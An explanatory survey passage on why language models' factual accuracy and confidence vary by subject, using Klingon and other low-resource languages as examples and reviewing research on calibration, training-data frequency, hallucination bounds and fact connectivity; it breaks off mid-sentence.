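# Why a language model is accurate on some subjects in a low-resource language and not others, and what its confidence shows

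## Confidence, calibration and the uneven spread of training text

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Most of the information it can give about the world comes from those documents, which contain an enormous amount about English grammar and almost nothing about the verbs of a language with a few hundred speakers. The model nevertheless answers questions about both in similarly fluent prose. Languages with little text are therefore useful for studying how a model's accuracy varies by subject and whether its confidence varies with it.

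Suppose someone asks a model, in English, how the grammar of Klingon works, the language that the linguist Marc Okrand developed for the Star Trek films. The model correctly answers that the object comes first, then the verb, then the subject, and that Klingon builds its words mostly by adding suffixes. The person then asks for the Klingon for "A woman is reading", which is *laDtaH be'*. The model's answer has the right apostrophes and odd capitals, but it isn't Klingon, or isn't that sentence. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 21 invented languages, tested twelve models on this sentence, and all ten with freely downloadable parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) got it wrong. It did not test whether they could explain the grammar, so the correct explanation in this example is only an illustration.

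Part of the explanation is probably that the requests require different knowledge. Klingon word order is a single fact that anyone describing the language is likely to mention. The vocabulary is a long list of separate facts (Jeong and colleagues collected 1,427 entries), and Okrand made the words up instead of adapting them from natural languages, so knowing Latin or German is little help in guessing them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a study of how many facts models of different sizes hold, uses the word "incompressible" for facts like these, which reasoning cannot supply. In Li's example, a model may be able to narrow a founding year to somewhere between 1500 and 2025, but picking the right year still takes about nine bits of stored information. A model likewise needs to have stored the Klingon verb for "read" to get it right.

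### What "knowing a language" runs together

Klingon is a constructed language, meaning that someone deliberately invented it. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, reserve the term for inventions meant to be as expressive as natural languages, which excludes programming languages. Klingon is also a low-resource language, meaning that little text in it is available for training. A language can be one without being the other. Esperanto is also constructed, but Jeong and colleagues found nearly 21 million sentence pairs for it, against about 40,000 for Klingon. Most low-resource languages are natural. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, sorted languages into six classes by their digital resources, with 2,191 in the bottom class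 and seven, including Spanish, in the top.

To say that a model "knows" such a language is to lump together what it learned from four kinds of text:

- text about the language, such as grammars and encyclopedia articles, often in English;
- text in the language, such as stories, forum posts and translated sentences;
- text about the wider world, mostly in other languages, on which the model has to draw when someone asks it a general question in this one;
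- text on local matters that people have recorded only in this language.

Unlike most languages, Klingon has plenty of text written about it, thanks to a published dictionary with a grammar in English and a large number of fans. Arčon and colleagues turned the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of grammatical features, into multiple-choice questions on 2,660 languages. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had an average accuracy of 0.367 across the features, compared with 0.539 for always picking the most common answer to each question. In a better-documented sample of 100 languages, its accuracy ranged from 0.702 for modern Hebrew to 0.254 for Maricopa, a language of Arizona. Newer models may well do better, but accuracy varies so much between languages that a model cannot produce a correct grammar lesson for every one.

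Text about a language is also no substitute for text in it. Researchers have put material such as the 500-page grammar book for Kalamang, a newly documented language absent from models' training data, into a model's prompt and asked for translations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the book's explanations from its example sentences. Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 0.7 points on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, which was not a significant gain. Removing the examples lowered the score by up to 8 points. The book was in the prompt rather than the training data, so the result applies to the Klingon case only by analogy. It still fits, because writing a sentence requires the exact forms of the words, and a description of the grammar contains few of them.

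To answer a question in Zulu about a world fact, such as who painted the *Mona Lisa*, a model needs to understand Zulu and use something it very likely learned in English or Italian. Researchers call this use in one language of something learned in another cross-lingual transfer. It can't help with a question about a village council that only a Zulu newspaper covered, because the model couldn't have learned the answer in another language.

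Local facts of this sort can be scarce in training text even when the language is not. Li has for years asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university whose challenges have idiosyncratic Chinese titles. In May 2024 GPT-4o confirmed that the contest existed but made up the names of challenges. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Chinese is a high-resource language, yet GPT-4o's failure looks just like the Klingon one, with the general description right and the particulars invented. Coverage should therefore be judged by subject, since language is only one reason a subject may be poorly covered.

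### Knowledge density and its stand-ins

Knowledge density here means how much training text relates to a subject and how richly that text links the subject to others. It is a property of the training text, not of the model. In a single model's training text, it may be high for Klingon word order and low for Klingon kitchen utensils.

Nobody directly measures how much training text bears on a fact, because most developers do not publish their training data, and even with the data it is hard to say which documents are relevant. Researchers count stand-ins instead. For quantity, Li used the number of documents in Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages) that mention a thing, along with Wikipedia page views and, for scientists, citations. Jeong and colleagues searched the published training corpus of one open model for eight-token sequences from each invented language (a token is a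 word or a piece of one). For linkage, the usual stand-ins are the number of links to and from a page, or the number of neighbours a thing has in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as connections between things.

Exact-match counts and citation counts can both mislead. Exact-match counts miss paraphrases. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that a substantial share of the test data's sequences of four or more words never occurred verbatim in the training corpus, but the corpus may have stated the same facts in other words. Li noticed that a model could treat two researchers with similar citation counts entirely differently, tending to recognise the one whose work had broad impact and miss the one whose citations were scattered over many incremental papers. That observation is informal, but it hints that counting mentions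 leaves something out.

"Knowledge density" also has other meanings in the literature. ModelBest, a company that builds small models, uses it in its publicity to mean how much ability a model has for its size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) uses a related term, "capability density", which is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same performance, divided by the number the model actually has. Other measures count stored facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found in experiments that models store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) uses "bit-per-parameter density" in this sense. In *Schema for In-Context Learning* (2025), "knowledge density" means the similarity between a question and the prior knowledge retrieved to help answer it. The per-parameter measures describe how efficiently a model stores what it has learned,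 but they do not show which subjects its training text covered well, which is the question here.

### Three ways to read confidence

A model's confidence is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. An assured tone does not measure this, because a model can state a guess in a confident-sounding sentence. Researchers measure confidence in one of three ways.

They can read it from token probabilities. A model produces text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole statement is the product of these, or, in logarithms, a sum:

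log P(statement) = Σ log P(token *t* | all the tokens before it)

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, used this to compare rival statements, such as that a man named Balach Marri died in Afghanistan or that he died in Iran. They computed the sum for each statement and rescaled the results into probabilities that added up to 1. The highest probability is the model's confidence, so the confidence depends on which statements the researcher includes.

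They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the percentage is itself generated text, and models tend to favor certain numbers. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on models' self-assessment, describes a study in which over 75% of the figures that models gave on a 0-to-100 scale fell on just three values. A 0-to-20 scale gave more informative answers.

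Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times, perhaps in different words, and take the share of answers that match. Eight matching answers out of ten count as 80% confidence.

The three measures can differ widely for a single answer. For example, a model might give a wrong Klingon word for "spoon". Its token probabilities put 30% on that word and spread the rest over several similar-looking invented words. Asked how sure it is, the model writes "90%", a common figure in text of that kind. When the researcher repeats the question ten times, with the model set to favour its most likely tokens, it gives the same wrong word eight times. Each number measures something real, but a claim that a model is "confident" means little unless one knows which of them the researcher used.

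### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

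ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

In an invented example, a model answers 50 questions on a subject that its training text covers well and 50 on a subject with little coverage.

| Subject | Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 50 | 90% | 45 | 90% | 0 |
| Thin | 50 | 80% | 20 | 40% | 0.40 |

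The ECE is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.20, and all of it comes from the thin subject. The model's confidence matches its accuracy on half the questions and is double its accuracy on the other half, but someone who saw only the total might conclude that the model is moderately overconfident about everything.

Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model in the example scores about 0.77 overall, but it has the same 80% confidence in every answer on the thin subject. Within that subject the AUROC is therefore 0.5, and the confidence doesn't help a user tell which 20 of the 50 answers to trust.

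Repairing calibration can leave discrimination unchanged. Lowering the confidence on the thin subject to 40% reduces the ECE to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.77 because the order of the answers has not changed. Giving all 100 answers a confidence of 65%, the model's overall accuracy, also reduces the ECE to zero, but the AUROC falls to 0.5. A low ECE by itself is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

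The result also depends on how the researcher measures confidence. Kissling and colleagues tested models on 7,731 facts, using a variant of ECE that puts the same number of answers in every group. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, probabilities from a single wording of each statement gave an error of 0.193. Averaging over five wordings, with a zero for any wording that led to a different answer, lowered the error to 0.053 for the same model and facts. Comparing the calibration of two models therefore makes sense only if researchers measure confidence the same way in both.

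### The two disputes

Some researchers hold that accuracy follows fact frequency, the number of training documents that contain a fact. Others put more weight on connectivity, the number and variety of links between the fact and other things the model has learned. The two accounts are hard to separate because facts that are repeated often tend to be well connected too.

The other question is whether the model's confidence reflects self-knowledge, meaning some access to whether it has the answer, or familiarity, meaning how common the names and wording are, regardless of whether it has the fact. In the invented example, the drop from 90% to 80% on the thinly covered subject fits either explanation.

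## The view that accuracy follows how often a fact was seen

The simplest explanation for why accuracy varies is that a model learns facts through repetition in training. It usually answers correctly when many documents state a fact, and guesses when few do. Any difference in accuracy between Klingon word order and Klingon vocabulary would then come mainly from how often the training documents state the relevant facts.

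### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested this account in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using models that are now several generations old. For each trivia question, such as which city Dante was born in, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject (Dante) and the answer (Florence). Because exact-match searches miss paraphrases, they found these mentions by running an entity linker, a program that works out which person, place or thing a name refers to, over 2.1 terabytes of text.

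The count is a rough estimate of how often a fact appears. When Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The other 40% mentioned both names, or seemed to, but contained nothing relevant.

Even so, accuracy rose steadily with the count. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the English questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. That is a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, so training on five times as much text would help only a little.

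The questions about rare facts were easy enough to answer with the relevant text at hand, so their difficulty doesn't seem to explain why models are less accurate on them. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, and so were models that received the right paragraph in the prompt.

The number of documents mentioning the subject (such as Dante) or the answer (such as Florence) correlated with accuracy overall, so accuracy might follow their fame rather than the number of documents that connect them. But among questions whose subject and answer shared fewer than five documents, neither count predicted accuracy. This is some evidence against the view that connectivity matters most, because the number of documents about Dante is a crude measure of how much else a model could have learned about him, and a higher count didn't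 help when the fact itself was nearly absent. The comparison is not decisive, because models get so few of these questions right that there is little variation in accuracy to predict.

These results are correlations, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered portion of Common Crawl. They picked 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of these questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many such documents, but only slightly differently on questions that had few, where both models did badly.

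The experiment is good evidence that the documents produced the accuracy, but weaker evidence that the number of documents did. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had 30% less training, which probably hurt it a little on everything. More importantly, a document that mentions Dante and Florence usually also covers other things, such as his exile or the *Divine Comedy*. Deleting it makes one fact less frequent and also removes many of the links between that fact and others.

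### How far would models have to grow?

Kandpal and colleagues also asked whether larger models would solve the problem. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). They estimated that if this trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match human accuracy, but their introduction gives one quadrillion, a thousand times fewer.

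Neither figure deserves much weight. Even the smaller one is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest model on the line, and the extrapolation assumes that only size changes. Developers have since changed the training text and methods too. In the Hackergame example, Li got real challenge titles from a new model nine months after GPT-4o had given made-up ones, so coverage of an obscure subject can improve quickly.

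The claim that accuracy depends on frequency has held up better. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines model size and topic frequency in one formula for factual recall, and cites tests on a range of models in which accuracy was lower for rare facts than for common ones. The discussion of low-resource natural languages covers research on frequency and recall across twelve languages.

Both *Predictable Confabulations* and Li cite work on "knowledge overshadowing", in which frequent knowledge suppresses related but less frequent knowledge. For instance, a model asked which city an obscure poet named Dante came from might answer Florence, the home of the famous Dante. If so, accuracy on a fact depends on how often related facts appear in the training data, as well as on how often the fact itself does.

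### Repetition without connections

In ordinary text, frequent facts are usually well connected to other facts, so a cleaner test of frequency needs facts that are unrelated to each other. For *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li generated up to 20 million fictitious people and drew each one's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. A person's birth city therefore doesn't help predict their university. A model can only store each fact separately, and the experimenters control how many times each one appears in training.

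They trained small models, from 1 million to 500 million parameters. With about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit. Leaving names aside, one person's details come to about 47.6 bits, so a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of some 4 million people after 1,000 exposures and about 2 million after 100. (An exposure is one presentation of the fact, in any wording. Whether the wording has to vary is a matter for the connectivity account.)

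A tenfold cut in repetition therefore only halved storage in these models, which were trained only on biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the storage of facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, storage came within a factor of 1.3 of what 100 exposures had achieved without the useless text. Real training text is also a mixture, and most of it has nothing to do with any particular small language, so facts about such a language are probably closer to the case with useless text than to the case with biographies alone.

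The same experiments suggest that where a fact appears can matter as much as how often it appears. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful passage, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, although the number of exposures had not changed.

They also estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. BLOOM had 25 times as many parameters and still missed three quarters of the questions supported by around ten training documents. The estimate is rough, and BLOOM also had plenty of other text to learn from, in many languages, but the comparison suggests that it missed rare facts more because it saw them too few times than because it lacked room to store them.

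### What repetition changes inside a model

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked at how models represent facts internally. A model turns a name such as "France" into a long list of numbers, or vector. For some relations, a single simple formula approximates how the model gets from the subject to the answer:

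*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the vector for the subject, *o* is the vector from which the model produces the answer, and *W* and *b* are numbers that stay the same for every subject in the relation, so the formula that leads from France to Paris also leads from other countries to their capitals. To test the formula, the researchers used it to alter a subject's vector, such as the one for Miles Davis, and checked whether the model then gave his instrument as the guitar instead of the trumpet. A relation's score is the share of such edits that worked.

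Across 24 relations, the score correlated strongly (0.82) with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text, and less strongly with how often the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) appeared at all. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scores were reliably above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a model of similar size, and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether the appearances came early or late in training made no difference in the OLMo models.

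These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they do not mean that a model learns an individual fact the thousandth time it appears. The result does not clearly favour either side of the dispute. Frequency predicts when the formula appears, but a formula that covers every country and capital also links those facts to each other.

High accuracy doesn't always require hundreds of appearances. In the one relation that broke the pattern, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average and the linear formula worked poorly. The narrow choice of answers may be part of the explanation, since there are only 88 constellations, but Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model does it.

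They also tried to estimate from the model how often an answer appeared in its training text. Using the scores for linear formulas, their estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Using only the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct answer, their estimates were barely better than guessing the average. Token probability was therefore a poor guide to frequency in this test, which bears on the later question of whether a model's confidence reflects how often it saw a fact.

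### The share of statements that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, the share of training statements that appear exactly once sets a minimum for how often a model produces falsehoods.

Imagine a training set of *n* documents, each of which states one true fact. How likely is the next document to state a fact that none of them contains? Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but the training set provides an estimate. Take out one document at random and check whether its fact appears in any of the others. It doesn't if, and only if, that fact appears once in the whole set. The chance that the next document brings something new is therefore close to

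(number of facts that appear exactly once) ÷ *n*

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability, when writing freely, appear in real text with that same probability on average. If 5% of future text would state facts absent from the training set, a calibrated model must devote about 5% of its output to statements that are also absent from it. The model could shift a little of that probability onto facts it has seen, but they prove that the shift is small, because possible unseen statements far outnumber seen ones.

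Most of these new statements will be false. There are many more ways to get a fact wrong than right, and by assumption nothing in the training set indicates which unseen statements are true. The model ends up producing falsehoods at about the rate at which real text would produce new facts. In full, with probability at least 1 − δ,

false share of output ≥ share that appear once − miscalibration − 3*e*⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*)

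Miscalibration is the gap between the model's output and the statistics of real text. The term with *s* accounts for the possibility that true statements are more common than assumed, and it is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. The last term accounts for sampling error.

The table compares two invented subjects with 1,000 training statements each. On the well-covered subject, 50 statements give a fact that appears nowhere else, compared with 600 on the thin subject. The table gives the minimum at 99% probability, assuming perfect calibration and vastly more false statements than true ones.

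| Subject | Statements that appear once | Estimated false share | Minimum with 1,000 statements | Minimum with 1,000,000 statements, same shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| Thin | 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 40% | 59% |

With 1,000 statements, the sampling term is about 20 percentage points, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the well-covered subject. The 5% and 60% are the figures one would expect, and the guarantee approaches them only as the amount of text grows.

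The share is a proportion of statements, not of distinct facts. If the other 950 statements on the well-covered subject consist of 95 facts stated ten times each, about a third of the subject's facts appear only once. The estimated false share is still 5%, because a calibrated model mostly writes about facts that appear repeatedly in the text.

The table treats the subjects as separate training sets. Kalai and Vempala extend the result to a single training set containing several kinds of fact, with a separate minimum rate of falsehoods for each kind. The same model can therefore produce many more falsehoods on one subject than on another, where it produces almost none, even if it learned both in the same way.

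They also showed that this minimum cannot be raised much in general. If a generator draws the Good–Turing share of its output from random unseen statements and the rest from facts in its training set, it is close to calibrated and produces falsehoods at no more than that rate.

### What the theorem assumes

A model is "calibrated" here if it writes statements as often as they appear in real text, whether or not its confidence in an answer matches its accuracy. Such a model can still give each individual falsehood a very low probability, so the theorem leaves open whether its probabilities could be used to warn a user.

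The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that they can't be worked out from a rule. What someone had for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary. The fact that 17 is less than 252,395 follows from a rule, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get it wrong. The assumption holds well for invented words with no natural source, like those of Klingon, but poorly for words that a Spanish speaker could half guess.

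The theorem describes text that a model writes without being asked a question, so the 60% in the table is not a prediction of how many questions about the thin subject the model will get wrong. Kalai and Vempala suspect that prompts make falsehoods more likely.

A model could avoid most falsehoods by writing "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise produce an unseen statement. But people seldom write that in the middle of a factual document, so the model would no longer match its training text. The theorem's miscalibration term would grow, and the minimum rate of falsehoods would fall. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with what developers do after the initial training, when they reduce falsehoods but make the model somewhat less calibrated. For a chatbot that has had this further training, the theorem describes a pressure toward error but doesn't make any particular error rate unavoidable.

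The argument does not apply to facts that appear more than once in the training data. Models have often made up books and articles, but most real titles appear in several places, so Kalai and Vempala look for another cause, such as limited capacity. BLOOM's 25% accuracy on questions with around ten relevant documents also needs another explanation. The argument gives only a minimum error rate, and actual rates can be well above it.

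### Testing the share experimentally

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. The models generated each item based only on the one before it. As the researchers raised the share of training records that appeared once from 0% to 100%, the rate at which the models generated false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

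Fifty per cent is lower than the share alone would suggest, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the share. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied with the type and size of model, so they claim only that the direction holds. They then fine-tuned (further trained) versions of T5 and GPT-2, two older language models, on invented biographies. With lower shares, the models again produced fewer falsehoods, and they also learned faster.

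In their most interesting experiment, Miao and Kearns kept the share fixed and repeated 5% of the examples ten times each, late in the training of a small T5 model. The rate of falsehoods dropped by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. In the two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased falsehoods, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes a model stick to facts it has learned well. That would reduce falsehoods in free writing without teaching the model anything about the rare facts, so the rate of falsehoods can change independently of accuracy on questions, which is what matters to a user who asks for a specific Klingon word.

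The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true could be false, because facts are connected. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for a limited set of promising candidates. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model should produce one true new statement for every false one within that set. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and counted matches with results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models made more correct discoveries when their training sets had more facts that appeared only once. So the Good–Turing share is better understood as the amount of new material a calibrated model will produce. How much of that material is false depends on what the model can infer from the rest of what it has learned.

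### Where counts fall short

The most careful counts so far support the frequency view but also show its limits. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled every mention of more than 7 million people, places and things in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", then trained models of up to a billion parameters on the text. The models answered 7.4% of all questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. The number of passages containing both predicted accuracy better than the number containing either one, and better than page views, the usual measure of popularity.

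But when Gottesman and colleagues tested the largest model at intervals during training, they found that it learned some rare facts and forgot some common ones. Among facts that appeared 1 to 10 times in an interval, 8% were newly learned. Among those that appeared more than 1,000 times, the model forgot 5.2%. Some of this may be noise, since a small model can alternate between two answers. However, the timing also differed by type of fact, with learning about countries and learning about religions peaking at different stages. On the most frequent facts, the model tended to do better when the passages named both things the fact connects instead of using a pronoun or description. The researchers conclude that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets.

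Increasing the model's size from 170 million to a billion parameters also made little difference to accuracy on facts with fewer than 100 shared passages, though it improved accuracy on the others. Kandpal and colleagues had found that accuracy on rare facts improved steadily with size, but they tested models of up to 176 billion parameters, so the two results may describe different parts of the same curve.

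Many studies can't count how often a fact appears in the training text, so they use a database instead. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) compared how often things appear in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, with how often their names appear in Dolma, the training text of the OLMo models, and found a correlation of only 0.29. When Kandpal and colleagues counted documents for the same trivia questions in five different text collections, the rankings correlated at 0.87 or higher. Another body of text is apparently a much better substitute for the training text than a database is, at least for the subjects of trivia questions.

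The true relation between frequency in Wikidata and frequency in Dolma may be somewhat stronger than 0.29, because He et al. counted every alias of each name, and Gottesman et al. found that searching by alias brings in many false matches ("Buffalo" is a city, an animal and a football team). Even so, a study that finds no effect of frequency in Wikidata may be weak evidence about the effect of frequency in training text.

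He and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy on the same fact can depend on the order of the names in the question, which the number of documents containing both names cannot explain. They asked OLMo2-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, about married couples in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other at most 1,000 times. The model correctly answered yes for 71% of couples when asked whether the famous person was married to the obscure one, and for 45% when the names were swapped. The gap disappeared when both names were common.

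He and colleagues suggest that famous names usually come first in sentences, so the model is trained more often to go from the famous name to the obscure one. Accuracy might then still follow frequency if each direction is counted separately. But every couple in the test was married, so a model that is simply more likely to answer yes when a question opens with a famous name would produce the same gap.

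## The view that accuracy follows what a fact is connected to

Some researchers think a model's accuracy on a fact depends on what it has learned to link that fact to, starting with the name that a question about it will mention. Their main evidence is that a model can be trained on a fact hundreds of times, reproduce the sentence that states it, and still answer a simple question about it incorrectly.

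### One wording or several

An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) tested this with 100,000 fictitious people. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote a six-sentence biography of each person and trained a small model only on these biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and asked it the same questions about the other half. For the other half, its training had included only the biographies.

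| Biographies for each person | Accuracy on later questions |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Training lasted equally long in each case, so each person appeared about 540 times whether they had one biography or five. With five, each text appeared only about 108 times. More repetition didn't help when there was only one biography. A model more than five times the size, after 1,350 passes over the same texts, still had an accuracy close to zero, although it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly.

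To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each detail off the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, a probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply those earlier details. With five shuffled wordings, the probes could read nearly every detail as soon as the name had appeared. The explanation also fits the model's 33% accuracy on birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the fixed biographies.

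Variety of this kind is connectivity only in a narrow sense, because it ties a detail to a name but adds no links to other facts. It also makes the evidence for the frequency view harder to interpret. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents, and different documents usually word a fact differently, so their counts partly measure variety.

Another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments is harder to explain by how often a fact appears in training. They started with training data that had one biography per person, added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each, and then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the obscure people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the researchers had added no text about them. If training was no longer than before, each obscure biography appeared about a sixth as often. Replacing the celebrities with Wikipedia and books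 did not have this effect, and the gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format. So a model may be able to answer a question about a rare fact because it learned many other facts stated in the same way.

A model can also learn to answer questions about a fact without seeing it worded in several ways. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the original training instead of saving them for later, the model's accuracy on the other half was 86.6% with only one biography per person.

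### Explanations in place of repeats

Those models were small and were trained only on biographies. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that already had ordinary training. One such fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After training on repeated statements of a fact, the models could often state it but not use it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The share of answers that at least contained the fact was 26–28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question. When the training used 24 varied examples of each fact, the gap was 3–4 points.

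Some of the varied examples stated consequences of the fact, which might have given answers away. But 24 rewordings and simple recall questions alone cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, while extending the repetitive training to 192 steps did not close it.

O'Neill and colleagues also taught the models twenty facts in a row. At the end, the models answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly after repetitive training and 46% after varied training. In a follow-up, however, retention depended on how the researchers taught the *later* facts, and varying the wording of the original fact made no clear difference. The gap between 1% and 46% is therefore probably not further support for connectivity.

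Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, collected 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in the training text of the OLMo 2 models. They trained the models on the documents themselves, on paraphrases, or on explanations of the documents written as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page. Every version contained the same number of tokens about the documents. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained under conditions close to those of its original training.

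| Text added | Facts stated in the documents | Inferences from them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Documents and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Documents, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The explanations contained the tested phrases less often than the documents did, so accuracy rose while the frequency of the answers fell. However, the gain on stated facts was only about five points, and a 1-billion-parameter model benefited little. Explanations alone also did worse than plain repetition on a different test, which measured the probability the model gave to the exact words that complete a sentence. The spelling of a Klingon verb must also be exact, so repetition may matter more there than the table suggests.

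Paraphrases hardly helped in this experiment, although they had greatly improved the results with invented biographies. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing helps only when the model updates its parameters after small batches of text, which may explain why earlier studies disagree. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that variety in the training text can slow learning, although models trained with very little of it fail in unfamiliar contexts.

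### Writing out the links in a small set of texts

If links between facts matter, adding them to the training text should improve accuracy even without adding new facts. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried this with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. They had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text, then write passages about how pairs and triplets of them are related in that text. They then trained Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the resulting 455 million tokens.

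Before the training, the model correctly answered 39.5% of four-choice questions about the texts without access to them. After the training, it answered 56.2% correctly. Training on the original texts alone slightly lowered its accuracy. Without either kind of training, the model scored 60.4% when a search system put relevant passages in its prompt.

The new text was 350 times as long as the old, so each fact also appeared far more often. Yang and colleagues partly controlled for this by training on simple rephrasings of the texts, which helped less than the same amount of linked text. But they stopped rephrasing at 38 million tokens, so nobody knows how well it would have worked at full length. GPT-4 might also have added information about the books from its own training. That can't account for the whole result, because GPT-4 answered only 51.3% of the questions correctly without the texts.

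Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple mathematical model. Imagine a grid with a row and a column for everything the texts mention. A cell contains 1 if the language model knows how its row and column are related, and 0 if not. Suppose one sentence says that Vera owns the mill and another that the mill is in Harrow. Training on these sentences fills the cells for Vera and the mill and for the mill and Harrow, but leaves the cell for Vera and Harrow empty. The rewriting process picks a pair at random, looks for a chain of stated relations from one to the other, and writes out what it finds. After *t* rounds, the share of filled cells is roughly

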